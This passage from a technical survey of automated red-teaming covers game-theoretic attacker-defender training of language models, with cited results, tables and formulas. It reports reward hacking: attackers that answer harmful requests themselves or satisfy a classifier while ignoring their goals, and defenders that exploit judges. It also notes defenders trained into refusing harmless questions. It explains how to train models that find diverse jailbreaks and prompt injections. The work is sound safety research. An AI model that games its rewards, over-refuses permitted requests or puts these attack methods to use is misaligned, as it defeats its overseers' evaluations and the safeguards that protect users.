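Equal weighting is slow because old checkpoints stay in the average. By round 12 the defender's history contains d1 once, d2 four times and d3 seven times, and a3 becomes the best attack against that average only then. (If both ties go to the newer strategy, the rounds are 3 and 7.) The one-sided rule in the third row avoids this delay because the attacker doesn't have to beat defenders that are no longer in use.

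### Training against the latest opponent

Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta built an early loop of this kind in *MART* (2023). The attacker and the defender both started as versions of LLaMA, a model with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The attacker's first examples were about 1,700 prompts written by people. In each round the attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones, and the defender answered them. Two reward models, trained to predict human ratings, scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the defender trained on its own answers that scored well on both.

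The following table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model marked as unsafe.

| Source of the prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, held out from training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public harmlessness test | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker, newly written each round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

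The two fixed tests show no sign of a cycle, so the defender apparently retained what it had learned over the four rounds. The fall from 32% to 10% in the last row is harder to interpret. It could mean that the defender had become robust or that the attacker had stopped keeping up, and only cross-play could distinguish the two. The run was also short. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because too few successful attacks remained to train on, and they suggested that further progress would need human testers or other kinds of attack.

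The improvement looks larger when measured by the safety reward model, which had also selected the training data. By that measure, unsafe answers to the held-out prompts fell by 84.7%, while human raters saw a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. Helpfulness on ordinary questions dropped by 3–4% between the first round and the last.

Ge and colleagues also tested other attack methods in the loop. Suffixes optimised by gradient search drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost this advantage after the defender's first round of fine-tuning, perhaps because such strings are easy to recognise. An attack can therefore be the best response to the current defender but contribute little to training later ones.

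Several later systems update the attacker and defender simultaneously instead of alternating between them. Liu and colleagues do this through self-play, while *MAGIC* uses a separate attacker and defender. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker's reward for each task is the negative of the defender's average reward. Because the defender's reward covers both safety and usefulness, the attacker also gains by making the defender fail at its ordinary work. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker separately, because otherwise the defender tends to dominate.

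### Keeping past opponents

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cycle in the four-by-four example appears in training. A defender learns to resist one pattern of attack and forgets how to resist an earlier one, the attacker goes back to the earlier pattern, and the defender has to learn to resist it again. The paper's system, ARLAS, therefore uses the one-sided rule from the table above. It keeps every past attacker and draws one at random, with equal probability, for each of the defender's training episodes. The attacker trains only against the latest defender, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of earning reward with tricks that work only on outdated models.

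The defender in ARLAS is an agent that carries out tasks on simulated web pages while holding invented private details such as a password. At each step the attacker adds text to the page. The attacker wins if a simple text-matching program finds any of the private details in the agent's next action. The agent wins by finishing the task. If it fails or runs out of time, both sides lose a point, so the game isn't quite zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues describe it as zero-sum.

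Both models first imitated successful episodes from a set of 10,000 that larger models had generated. Reinforcement learning then ran for 15 iterations, with 128 tasks and 16 episodes per task. With equal weighting, the newest of 15 attackers takes part in only about 7% of the defender's episodes by the end of such a run.

Wang and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on unseen tasks. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the starting model, later defenders leaked less to any given attacker, and later attackers got more out of any given defender. When both came from the same stage, attack success rose as training went on, whereas in MART it was falling by the end. The defender improved in both cases, so the success rate of the current attacker against the current defender is a poor measure of safety.

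To test whether the pool mattered, Wang and colleagues trained another agent the same way but against only the latest attacker. On the unseen web tasks, this agent did better than the original model but clearly worse than full ARLAS. The results on AgentDojo, a separate prompt-injection benchmark, are less decisive.

| Gemma 3 12B on AgentDojo | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
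| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS, latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, an older self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that training against a population is critical. But SPAG also trains against only the latest opponent, and it did as well as ARLAS. SPAG uses a different learning objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population, but its result shows that an agent could reach 5.4% without a pool. All the differences are small. With Qwen3 14B as the starting model, ARLAS lowered attack success from 1.6% to 1.4%.

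CoER keeps past opponents for both sides. Its setting is similar, with an agent that uses tools and an attacker that plants instructions in the tools' output. Programs check separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished its task. Of the training runs that include an attack, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair a past attacker with the current defender, 25% pair the current attacker with a past defender, and 10% use fixed attack templates. The newest attacker therefore appears in 53% of the attacked runs the defender learns from, far more often than under ARLAS.

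CoER has room for only four past models per side, so it must choose which to keep. A new checkpoint first plays at least 224 trial runs, 32 in each of seven task areas. Its chance of a permanent place then rises with its average reward. This favours all-rounders over specialists, even though an equilibrium may require specialists. In the four-by-four example, if attackers a1, a2 and a3 had each played d1, d2 and d3 equally often, CoER's formula would give a3 a 6% chance of the first free place, although a3 has a weight of 27% in the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues call the score a heuristic.

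They also compared four ways of using history, each in a single training run. The defenders faced the same 1,187 attacked tasks, and the attackers faced the original, untrained model.

| Past opponents kept | Attacks that succeed on the trained defender | Tasks completed safely | Success of the trained attacker on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Past attackers only | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
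| Past defenders only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Keeping both kinds of past opponent raised the attacker's success by 8 points but lowered the defender's failure rate by only 2, a difference that a second training run might not reproduce. Keeping only past attackers, as ARLAS does, made almost no difference to the defender. Later fine-tuning on examples from stronger models helped the defender much more, reducing attack success from about 26% to 0.2%.

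The next table sorts the systems by rule. OpenAI's GPT-Red trained against several defenders at once, so it also belongs among the systems with a population.

| System | Attacker trains against | Defender trains against | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART, by Ge and colleagues | Latest defender | Prompts from the latest attacker | Latest only, in turns |
| Liu and colleagues, *MAGIC*, *AgentSafeEvo*, *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Current defender | Current attacker | Latest only, both at once |
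| ARLAS, by Wang and colleagues | Latest defender | All past attackers equally | Fictitious play on one side |
| CoER, by Zhang and colleagues | Current defender (62%), past defenders (38%) | Current attacker (53%), past attackers (33%), templates (13%) | Mainly latest, with selected past opponents |
| Gamified Red Teaming Solver, by Ma and colleagues | Weighted mixture of all pooled defenders | Weighted mixture of all pooled attackers | Equilibrium weights |

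### The Gamified Red Teaming Solver

Ma and colleagues' Gamified Red Teaming Solver is the most literal version of the double-oracle loop for language models. It is an explicit form of PSRO that fills in and solves a payoff matrix during training. The attackers, the defenders and the judge all started from a chat model with 3 billion weights that Stability AI released in 2023, a third the size of the models in CoER. Each turn in a training conversation was at most 50 tokens long.

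Every conversation has three rounds. The opening prompt comes from a collection of harmful requests, and the attacker writes the second and third prompts in response to the defender's answers. The judge, trained on human judgements about safety, scores each answer for toxicity, and a score above zero counts as a successful attack.

The pools begin with one attacker and one defender. The solver follows the usual PSRO loop and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as the oracle for both sides. Training each new model takes about 20,000 conversations. Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model rather than from its predecessor, so the attackers in the pool are separate responses, as in the original algorithm. If each side gains one model per iteration, the matrix has 256 entries after 15 iterations, including 31 added in the last iteration.

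The attacker also earns a bonus for being different from the attackers already in the pool $\Pi_A$. If $\sigma_D$ is the current mixture of defenders, the new attacker $\pi$ maximises

$$U(\pi,\sigma_D)+\tau\,f(\Pi_A\cup\{\pi\}),$$

where $U$ is the toxicity payoff, $f$ adds up the distances between the attackers' outputs, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The aim is to prevent mode collapse. Ma and colleagues give the example of an earlier attacker, trained against a fixed defender, for which questions about stealing made up 55% of the output and questions about killing another 23%. The defender's reward is the exact negative of the attacker's, bonus included, which keeps the game zero-sum but charges the defender for something it can hardly influence. The paper's convergence proposition requires the bonus to shrink to zero over time.

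Diversity still fell during training, but less steeply than for an attacker facing a fixed defender, so the bonus seems to have slowed the collapse. Attackers within the pool also differed clearly, with an automatic classifier labelling 26% of one attacker's prompts as violent and only 1% of another's.

Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 iterations. It is measured in units of the judge's toxicity score, for which the paper reports averages between about −15 and +10, so the remaining gap is relatively small. However, the pseudocode in the appendix computes exploitability for an equal mixture of the pooled models, so the figure may not apply to the equilibrium weights that the solver produces. The 0.8 is also a lower bound, because the best responses used to calculate it are 3-billion-weight models trained for a limited time.

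The cross-play results are easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from every stage against each other, and the corners of their results table look roughly like this:

| Prompts from | Original defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| The collection of opening prompts | 52% | 1% |
| The first attacker | 40% | close to 0% |
| The final attacker | 70% | 10% |

The final attacker does much better than the first against the same untrained defender, and the final defender resists the opening prompts almost completely. But the final attacker still succeeds against the final defender about one time in ten. Testing with the opening prompts alone would have missed nine tenths of the remaining risk. Within a conversation, high attack success rates tended to rise from one round to the next, while low rates tended to fall.

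Ma and colleagues compared the pool with the more common approach of training one side against a fixed opponent. Models trained against a fixed opponent did well against it but poorly against models from the solver's pool. An attacker trained this way pushed its fixed target to an average toxicity of +10.0, but a defender from the pool kept the average to −6.9 against the same attacker. A defender trained against a fixed attacker kept toxicity to −9.7 against that attacker, but the average was +7.4 against an attacker from the pool.

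The attackers' skill partly transferred to models they had not trained against. The next table gives their success rates in the third round of conversation against chat models popular at the time.

| Attacker | OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | Zephyr (7B) | Llama 2 Chat (13B) | Llama 2 Chat (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed defender | 19% | 24% | 4% | 3% |
| From iteration 5 of the solver | 34% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
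| From iteration 12 of the solver | 56% | 56% | 16% | 13% |

The attacker from iteration 12 was far better than the others against all four models, including one with more than twenty times as many weights as the attacker. The attacker from iteration 5 was no better overall than the one trained against a fixed opponent. Ma and colleagues picked these two from the pool for their strength, so the table shows what its most aggressive members could do, not what the equilibrium mixture would achieve. These results are weak evidence about attacks on the models of late 2026, which have had several more years of safety training and mostly work as agents with tools.

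### Does the game look like a spinning top?

Ma and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the shape of the game. In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that many real games of skill resemble a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is narrow at the bottom, where everyone plays badly in much the same way, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the tip, where only a few excellent strategies remain. If the hypothesis holds, a learner that trains against a single opponent can get stuck cycling through strategies in the middle, and a large, varied pool of opponents helps it move on to better ones.

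The variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during the solver's run. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a spinning-top shape and as confirmation that red-teaming needs a population.

Variance alone can't support that conclusion, because it measures how much payoffs differ, not whether they are circular. In one invented game, the attack success rate starts at 50%, rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of the attacker's skill, and falls by 10 for each unit of the defender's. The first attacker and defender have skill 0, and all later ones have skill 4. This game isn't circular, since a more skilled attacker does better against every defender. Yet the variance of the payoff matrix is 0 with one strategy per side, rises to 0.08 with two, and then falls to 0.071, 0.060 and 0.051 with three, four and five. Any loop that makes large early gains and small later ones can produce the same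 curve. A game can also be entirely circular and have a low variance. For example, dividing all the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors by 10 divides their variance by 100, but the game is still circular.

A better test would check whether the attackers' ranking in the cross-play results changes from one defender to another. The ranking stays the same in a game of pure skill but must change for circles to exist, as it does in the four-by-four example, where a1 does better than a2 against d1 and worse against d2. The solver's own cross-play mostly fits a game of pure skill, with later attackers stronger and later defenders safer. In the tests on outside models, however, the attacker from iteration 5 beat the fixed-opponent attacker by 15 points on OpenChat and lost to it by 3 points on Llama 2 13B. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of CoER's attackers varied with the defender.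 These are hints that the game has some circular structure, but they don't show that this structure is widest at middling levels of skill, which is the distinctive part of the spinning-top hypothesis.

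## Training an attacker to find a new attack

A training run used in place of the attacker's oracle returns only the best attack found during the run, which may be much weaker than the best possible attack.

### Inputs, updates and outputs

Training an attacker requires a defender, a judge and usually a goal, which describes the harmful behaviour the attacker should elicit. As in PSRO, the defender or mixture of defenders stays fixed while the attacker trains. Some systems give the attacker no goal and reward it for any harmful reply from the defender, so it can end up repeating one subject as well as one tactic.

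Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded such a run in detail. The attacker had 14 billion weights, and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, the defender answered them, and the judge gave each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each attack with the others for the same goal:

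$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. If only one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

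The run produces an attacker that can write more prompts, and a log of every prompt that worked during training. The log may be more useful, because it can contain kinds of attack that the final attacker no longer writes.

Attackers also learn to exploit the reward. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker commonly failed by answering the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender. The training code therefore sets part of the reward to zero when a prompt contains signs of an answer, such as numbered lists or blocks of code. A second language-model score measures whether the prompt is coherent and keeps to the goal.

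### Why the attacks become so similar

Most attackers train on a reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts, $r(x)$ is the expected score of the defender's reply to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the prompts readable, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

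Without the penalty, the expected reward is an average over the prompts the attacker writes. An average can't exceed its largest term, so sending the single best prompt every time is optimal. The double-oracle method can work with such an attacker. In the four-by-four example, each oracle call returned one attack, and the variety came from the pool. But a training run takes a lot of compute to find one attack, and this narrowing, called mode collapse, may leave the attacker stuck on the first attack that works when a better one exists.

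With the penalty, the optimal attacker is a spread-out distribution:

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a prompt that succeeds 90% of the time gets 2.7 times the weight of an equally natural prompt that succeeds 80% of the time, and at $\beta=0.01$ it gets 22,000 times the weight. A moderate penalty should therefore preserve many kinds of attack, but trained attackers often lose them.

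One reason is that leaving out whole kinds of attack lowers the attacker's objective only slightly. The objective $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If $\pi^*$ divides its weight equally among ten kinds of attack and the attacker writes only one of them, with the same relative probabilities as $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\ln 10$ below its maximum. That is 0.23 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.023 at $\beta=0.01$. Standard reinforcement learning also trains only on prompts the attacker currently writes, so a kind of attack that has disappeared gets no reward that would bring it back.

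In Tava's run against a fixed defender, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 1 of 26 test goals before training and on 20 after 24 updates. Meanwhile, the average distance between attacks written for the same goal fell to 52% of its original value. Tava calculated these distances from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the last four updates, 80% to 92% of the training attacks began with the same four words.

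The abandoned attacks still worked late in the run, succeeding 47% of the time, compared with 60% for attacks with the common opening. A reward that counts only success keeps shifting probability towards the more successful kind of attack, even when the alternatives also work well. Training the defender as well delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% to 63% of successful attacks in three other runs where the defender was also learning.

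Tava attributes the narrowing to the success-only reward. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update onwards, and attacks that resembled an earlier success did 10 to 15 points better than the rest. This explanation fits the mathematics above, but the evidence is correlational because Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing. Tava also ran each condition only once. The common opening may have succeeded because of a bias in the judge rather than a weakness in the defender.

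### Rewarding difference

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty, as Ma and colleagues did in their solver. In 2024, Hong and colleagues introduced a widely used version called curiosity-driven red-teaming, which adds a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. Such bonuses have had mixed results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a bonus slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal but raised diversity, as well as success on unfamiliar kinds. With some settings, however, the bonus made training collapse for no apparent reason.

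A bonus can also reward an attacker for varying its wording while it keeps using the same trick. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes a bonus for less predictable word choice that improved diversity slightly and was hard to tune. Another technique kept the randomness of individual tokens stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same. The paper therefore recommends measuring novelty at the level of strategies.

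In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated the choice of goals from the search for attacks. A language model first produces thousands of varied goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing dataset. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for judging the defender's reply. The attacker then trains on all the goals, so it can no longer earn a high reward on every goal by sticking to one subject.

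This leaves the problem of repeated tactics, which Beutel and colleagues address by letting the attacker make several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view. The reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{difference}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for that goal. $R_{\text{difference}}$ applies to later attempts and is lower the more the new attack resembles the most similar earlier one. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for ignoring one by doing well on another. Without the length term, attackers could look more diverse by padding their prompts with irrelevant text.

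In one version, the difference term compares attacks only by style. It finds the directions in which the embeddings of all the goals vary and removes those directions from each attack's embedding. The rest of the embedding should reflect how the attacker asks rather than what it asks for.

Beutel and colleagues tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. The following table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with diversity measured by distance between embeddings.

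| Attacker | Attack success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for differences in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

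Separating the goals gave a higher success rate and more diversity than the curiosity bonus, although the bonus's success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across three training runs.

But these success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the defender had done what the assigned goal required, the rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated ones. The reward had averaged the two judgements, and the attacker learned to satisfy the classifier and largely ignore its goals. The method worked better on prompt injection, where success was measured only by whether the defender had done what the goal required. The trained attackers succeeded 32–42% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted one, and their attacks were almost as diverse.

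### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$. A prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often instead of disappearing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way by minimising

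$$\left(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$.

The reward includes the reference model's probability of the prompt, so the target has the same general form as $\pi^*$ in the previous subsection. The advantage of a GFlowNet is that it can train on stored prompts as well as new ones, so a kind of attack that the attacker has stopped writing can still influence its training.

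Setting the balance between harm and naturalness is difficult. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that the judge rated almost equally effective, but the reference-model term favoured the plainest over each of the others by a factor of more than $10^{24}$. They therefore add a second stage, in which they collect all the prompts that passed a threshold for both harm and naturalness and train the original model to imitate them, weighting every prompt equally. This stage takes less than 5% of the total training time.

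GFlowNets can still collapse. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor estimates of $Z$ and noisy judges. Their version compares prompts in pairs so that $Z$ cancels out, and it skips pairs whose rewards are too close to tell apart. It also replaces the reference-model penalty with a simpler test, which rejects a prompt only if its least likely tokens are too improbable.

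With no constraint at all, the attacker found no successful attacks, because the judge gave gibberish a mildly positive score and training got stuck there. Replacing the usual penalty with the simpler test made the largest difference, raising the number of distinct attacks the pairwise version found from 20 to 108. The penalty that keeps an attacker's text readable can therefore also be a main reason it finds such a narrow range of attacks.

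The next table compares methods on 1,024 prompts each, against a defender with 1.5 billion weights. Kwon and colleagues grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups.

| Method | Attack success | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
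| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

PPO's 92% success rate represents about 940 successful prompts but only three different attacks. A developer who looked only at the success rate would see almost no difference between PPO and Stable-GFlowNet.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, guarantees variety by keeping an archive of prompts in a grid, with topics along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far. An existing language model rewrites stored prompts to fill or improve the cells, so the method doesn't train an attacker.

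Rainbow Teaming's grid covers only the kinds of attack its designers list. After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the defender to refuse Rainbow Teaming's prompts, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. The missing categories may be only part of the explanation, because the rewriting model never learns from its successes and may write weaker attacks.

### Active Attacks: changing the defender to move the attacker

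A developer can block the attacks already found instead of rewarding variety. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) does this with a loop around an ordinary attacker, which is a GFlowNet in the main experiments.

1. The attacker trains against the current defender for 1,000 steps. Every prompt whose harm score passes a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
2. The defender writes a refusal to each collected prompt, following an instruction to refuse, and then trains on these pairs. The old attacks stop earning much reward.
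3. The attacker goes back to its original weights, and the temporary store of prompts it trains on is emptied. The permanent collection stays.
4. The next round begins against the updated defender.

After 5,000 steps and four rounds of defender training, a final attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all the rounds, which avoids a bias towards the latest attacks. The developer samples 1,024 prompts from this attacker and uses them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original defender. The periodic defender training added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 and a half hours.

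This resembles the one-sided rule from the previous section, in which the defender trains on all past attacks and the attacker faces only the latest defender. Resetting the attacker makes each round a separate search, as in Ma and colleagues' solver. The attacker may still collapse within a round, but it has to collapse onto a new attack each time.

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small defenders on the prompts from each method and tested them against attacks from six methods. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, averaged here over the four defenders.

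| Prompts used to train the defender | All six attackers | GFlowNet attacker | Active Attacks attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.59% | 3.45% | 11.25% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 82.86% | 60.83% | 51.47% |
| GFlowNet | 91.00% | 97.89% | 71.86% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.71% | 99.76% | 99.56% |

The overall averages, 91.00% and 99.71%, understate the difference between the two GFlowNet methods because two of the six attackers were so weak that even the original defenders stopped 98% of their prompts. In the last column, which is more informative, 28% of the attacks from Active Attacks got past defenders trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts.

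The paper's abstract describes an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a relative gain of more than 400 times. The two figures are opposite directions of a cross-play test on one defender, Qwen2.5-1.5B, not results from before and after a change. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version trained on GFlowNet prompts, and the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version trained on Active Attacks prompts. The same calculation gives very different ratios for the other defenders.

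| Defender | Active Attacks against GFlowNet-trained defender | GFlowNet against Active Attacks-trained defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 450 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | about 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | about 120 |

The 0.07% corresponds to about two successful prompts out of 3,072 in three runs, and a third success would have cut the ratio to about 320. The 31.28% is also uncertain, because its standard deviation across the runs is 26 points. The gap in percentage points is a better summary, and it is between 24 and 31 for every defender. Kwon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between their method and the ordinary GFlowNet, with success rates of 22.5% in one direction and 0.03% in the other.

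The 99.71% defence rate comes from a test against attackers that had finished training before the final defender existed. Nobody trained a new attacker against that defender, so the result doesn't show that it is nearly unexploitable. During the loop, prompt diversity kept rising from round to round, which suggests that fresh attackers were still finding new kinds of prompt after each update to the defender.

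Prompt diversity levelled off after five rounds, which Yun and colleagues take to mean that a few rounds are enough. They plot the quality and diversity of the prompts for each round, but they don't report how many new attacks the attacker found in each round. The plateau could mean that few attacks remained, or it could reflect the limits of an attacker with 1.5 billion weights and prompts of at most 20 tokens.

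Some prompts in the collection were not really attacks. The paper's examples include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge had placed in its specialised-advice category. Training a defender to refuse such questions makes it less useful. Yun and colleagues found no drop in performance on six general benchmarks, but those test knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model refuses harmless requests.

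### When the search finds nothing

If a trained attacker finds no improvement, the defender may be robust, or the attacker may be too weak.

A search can fail because the attacker's early attempts succeed too rarely to train it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. All 16 attempts at a goal would then fail 85% of the time, so only about 14 of Tava's 96 goals would provide any training signal. With a 0.1% chance, only one or two would. Tava's code skips an update when fewer than 64 attacks, or four goals' worth, provide a signal, so an attacker with a 0.1% chance would hardly train at all. A defender with a serious weakness could then look safe because the attacker rarely found it.

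Success against a single defender, GPT-4.1, varied widely with the attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that a reasoning model with 9 billion weights succeeded on 0.5% of the goals in a standard test before attack training and on 71% afterwards. Before training, it often identified the task as adversarial and censored its output. Models that had only had their safety training removed succeeded on 12–55% of the goals, while a trained attacker with 14 billion weights and up to five turns of conversation reached 91%.

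Testing a defender with the method that produced its training data is especially misleading. The Qwen defender that Yun and colleagues trained on GFlowNet prompts blocked 99.8% of GFlowNet attacks, but Active Attacks succeeded against it 31% of the time. A developer who searched only with GFlowNets would have had good reason to stop searching.

The same training method can produce opposite results when only the random seed changes. Yun and colleagues used PPO with a novelty bonus to train three attackers, each with a different seed, against the original Gemma model, which had no extra training. The defence rate averaged 33.3% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is possible only if two of the rates were close to zero and the third was close to 100%. Two attackers therefore succeeded almost every time, and the third almost never did.

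## Training the defender, alone or together with the attacker

In the double-oracle method, each new defender is a best response to the attacker's current mixture, and the older defenders stay in the pool. Most developers instead keep training one network. It has to learn from new attacks without losing what it learned from old ones or becoming so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

### The update against a mixture of attacks

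The mixture $\sigma_A$ may come from a pool of attackers, an archive of prompts or a single attacker that is still learning. Training the defender means maximising

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma_A,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the defender with weights $\theta$, $y$ is its reply to prompt $x$, and $r$ rewards replies that are safe and useful. This is the attacker's objective with the roles reversed. The penalty keeps the defender close to the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which protects its general abilities but may also preserve some of its weaknesses.

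In each step, the defender answers a batch of prompts from the mixture, and the judge scores the answers. *MAGIC* and *AgentSafeEvo* use GRPO, which here compares several answers to the same prompt.

AdvGame, the system that Paulus and colleagues built, learns from comparisons in its main version. The defender writes two replies, the judge reads both and picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and training lowers the loss

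$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ grows when the defender shifts probability from the loser to the winner, relative to the original model. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only a ranking of the two replies, and Paulus and colleagues argue that language models rank more reliably than they score. When they had the judge score each reply separately, the rewards during training looked better, probably because the defender had learned to exploit the judge. But attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and ready-made jailbreaks, succeeded 14.1% of the time instead of 4.7%.

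### One network in place of a mixture

The textbook method ends with a random mixture of defenders. For a single exchange, one network could in principle reproduce that mixture exactly by giving each reply its average probability across the pool:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i\sigma_D(i)\,\pi_i(y\mid x).$$

One network can also do better than a mixture of defenders, because it reads the prompt before replying. In the four-by-four example, the best mixture allowed a success rate of 38.2%. A network that copied the best defender for each attack would limit a1 to 10%, a2 and a3 to 20%, and a4 to 30%. But if learning to resist one attack weakens the network's defense against another, training may produce a compromise like d4, which allows 40%.

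### Forgetting and replay

Lessons interfere when an update that helps against one attack hurts against another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of attack $i$'s success rate, meaning the direction in which a change to the weights raises that rate fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ against a mixture with probabilities $\sigma_i$ changes the success rate of attack $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta u_j\approx-\eta\sum_i\sigma_i\,(g_i\cdot g_j).$$

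If $g_i\cdot g_j$ is positive, training against attack $i$ also helps against attack $j$. If it is negative, training against $i$ makes the defender worse at resisting $j$ unless something else in the mixture compensates.

Suppose an old attack and a new one have gradients of length 1 and a dot product of −0.5. Training on the new attack alone lowers its success rate by $\eta$ and raises the old one's by $0.5\eta$. If a share $p$ of the training prompts comes from the old attack, the old attack's success rate changes by $-\eta(1.5p-0.5)$. The defender therefore avoids forgetting if $p$ is at least one third, and it still improves against the new attack if $p$ is below two thirds.

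Mixing old attacks into new training data in this way is called replay. ARLAS does it by keeping past attackers, and Active Attacks by keeping successful prompts. Under the textbook method, a defender that resists the old attack stays in the pool, so the next defender can train on a mixture that gives that attack no weight. A single network trained on the same mixture could forget how to resist the old attack.

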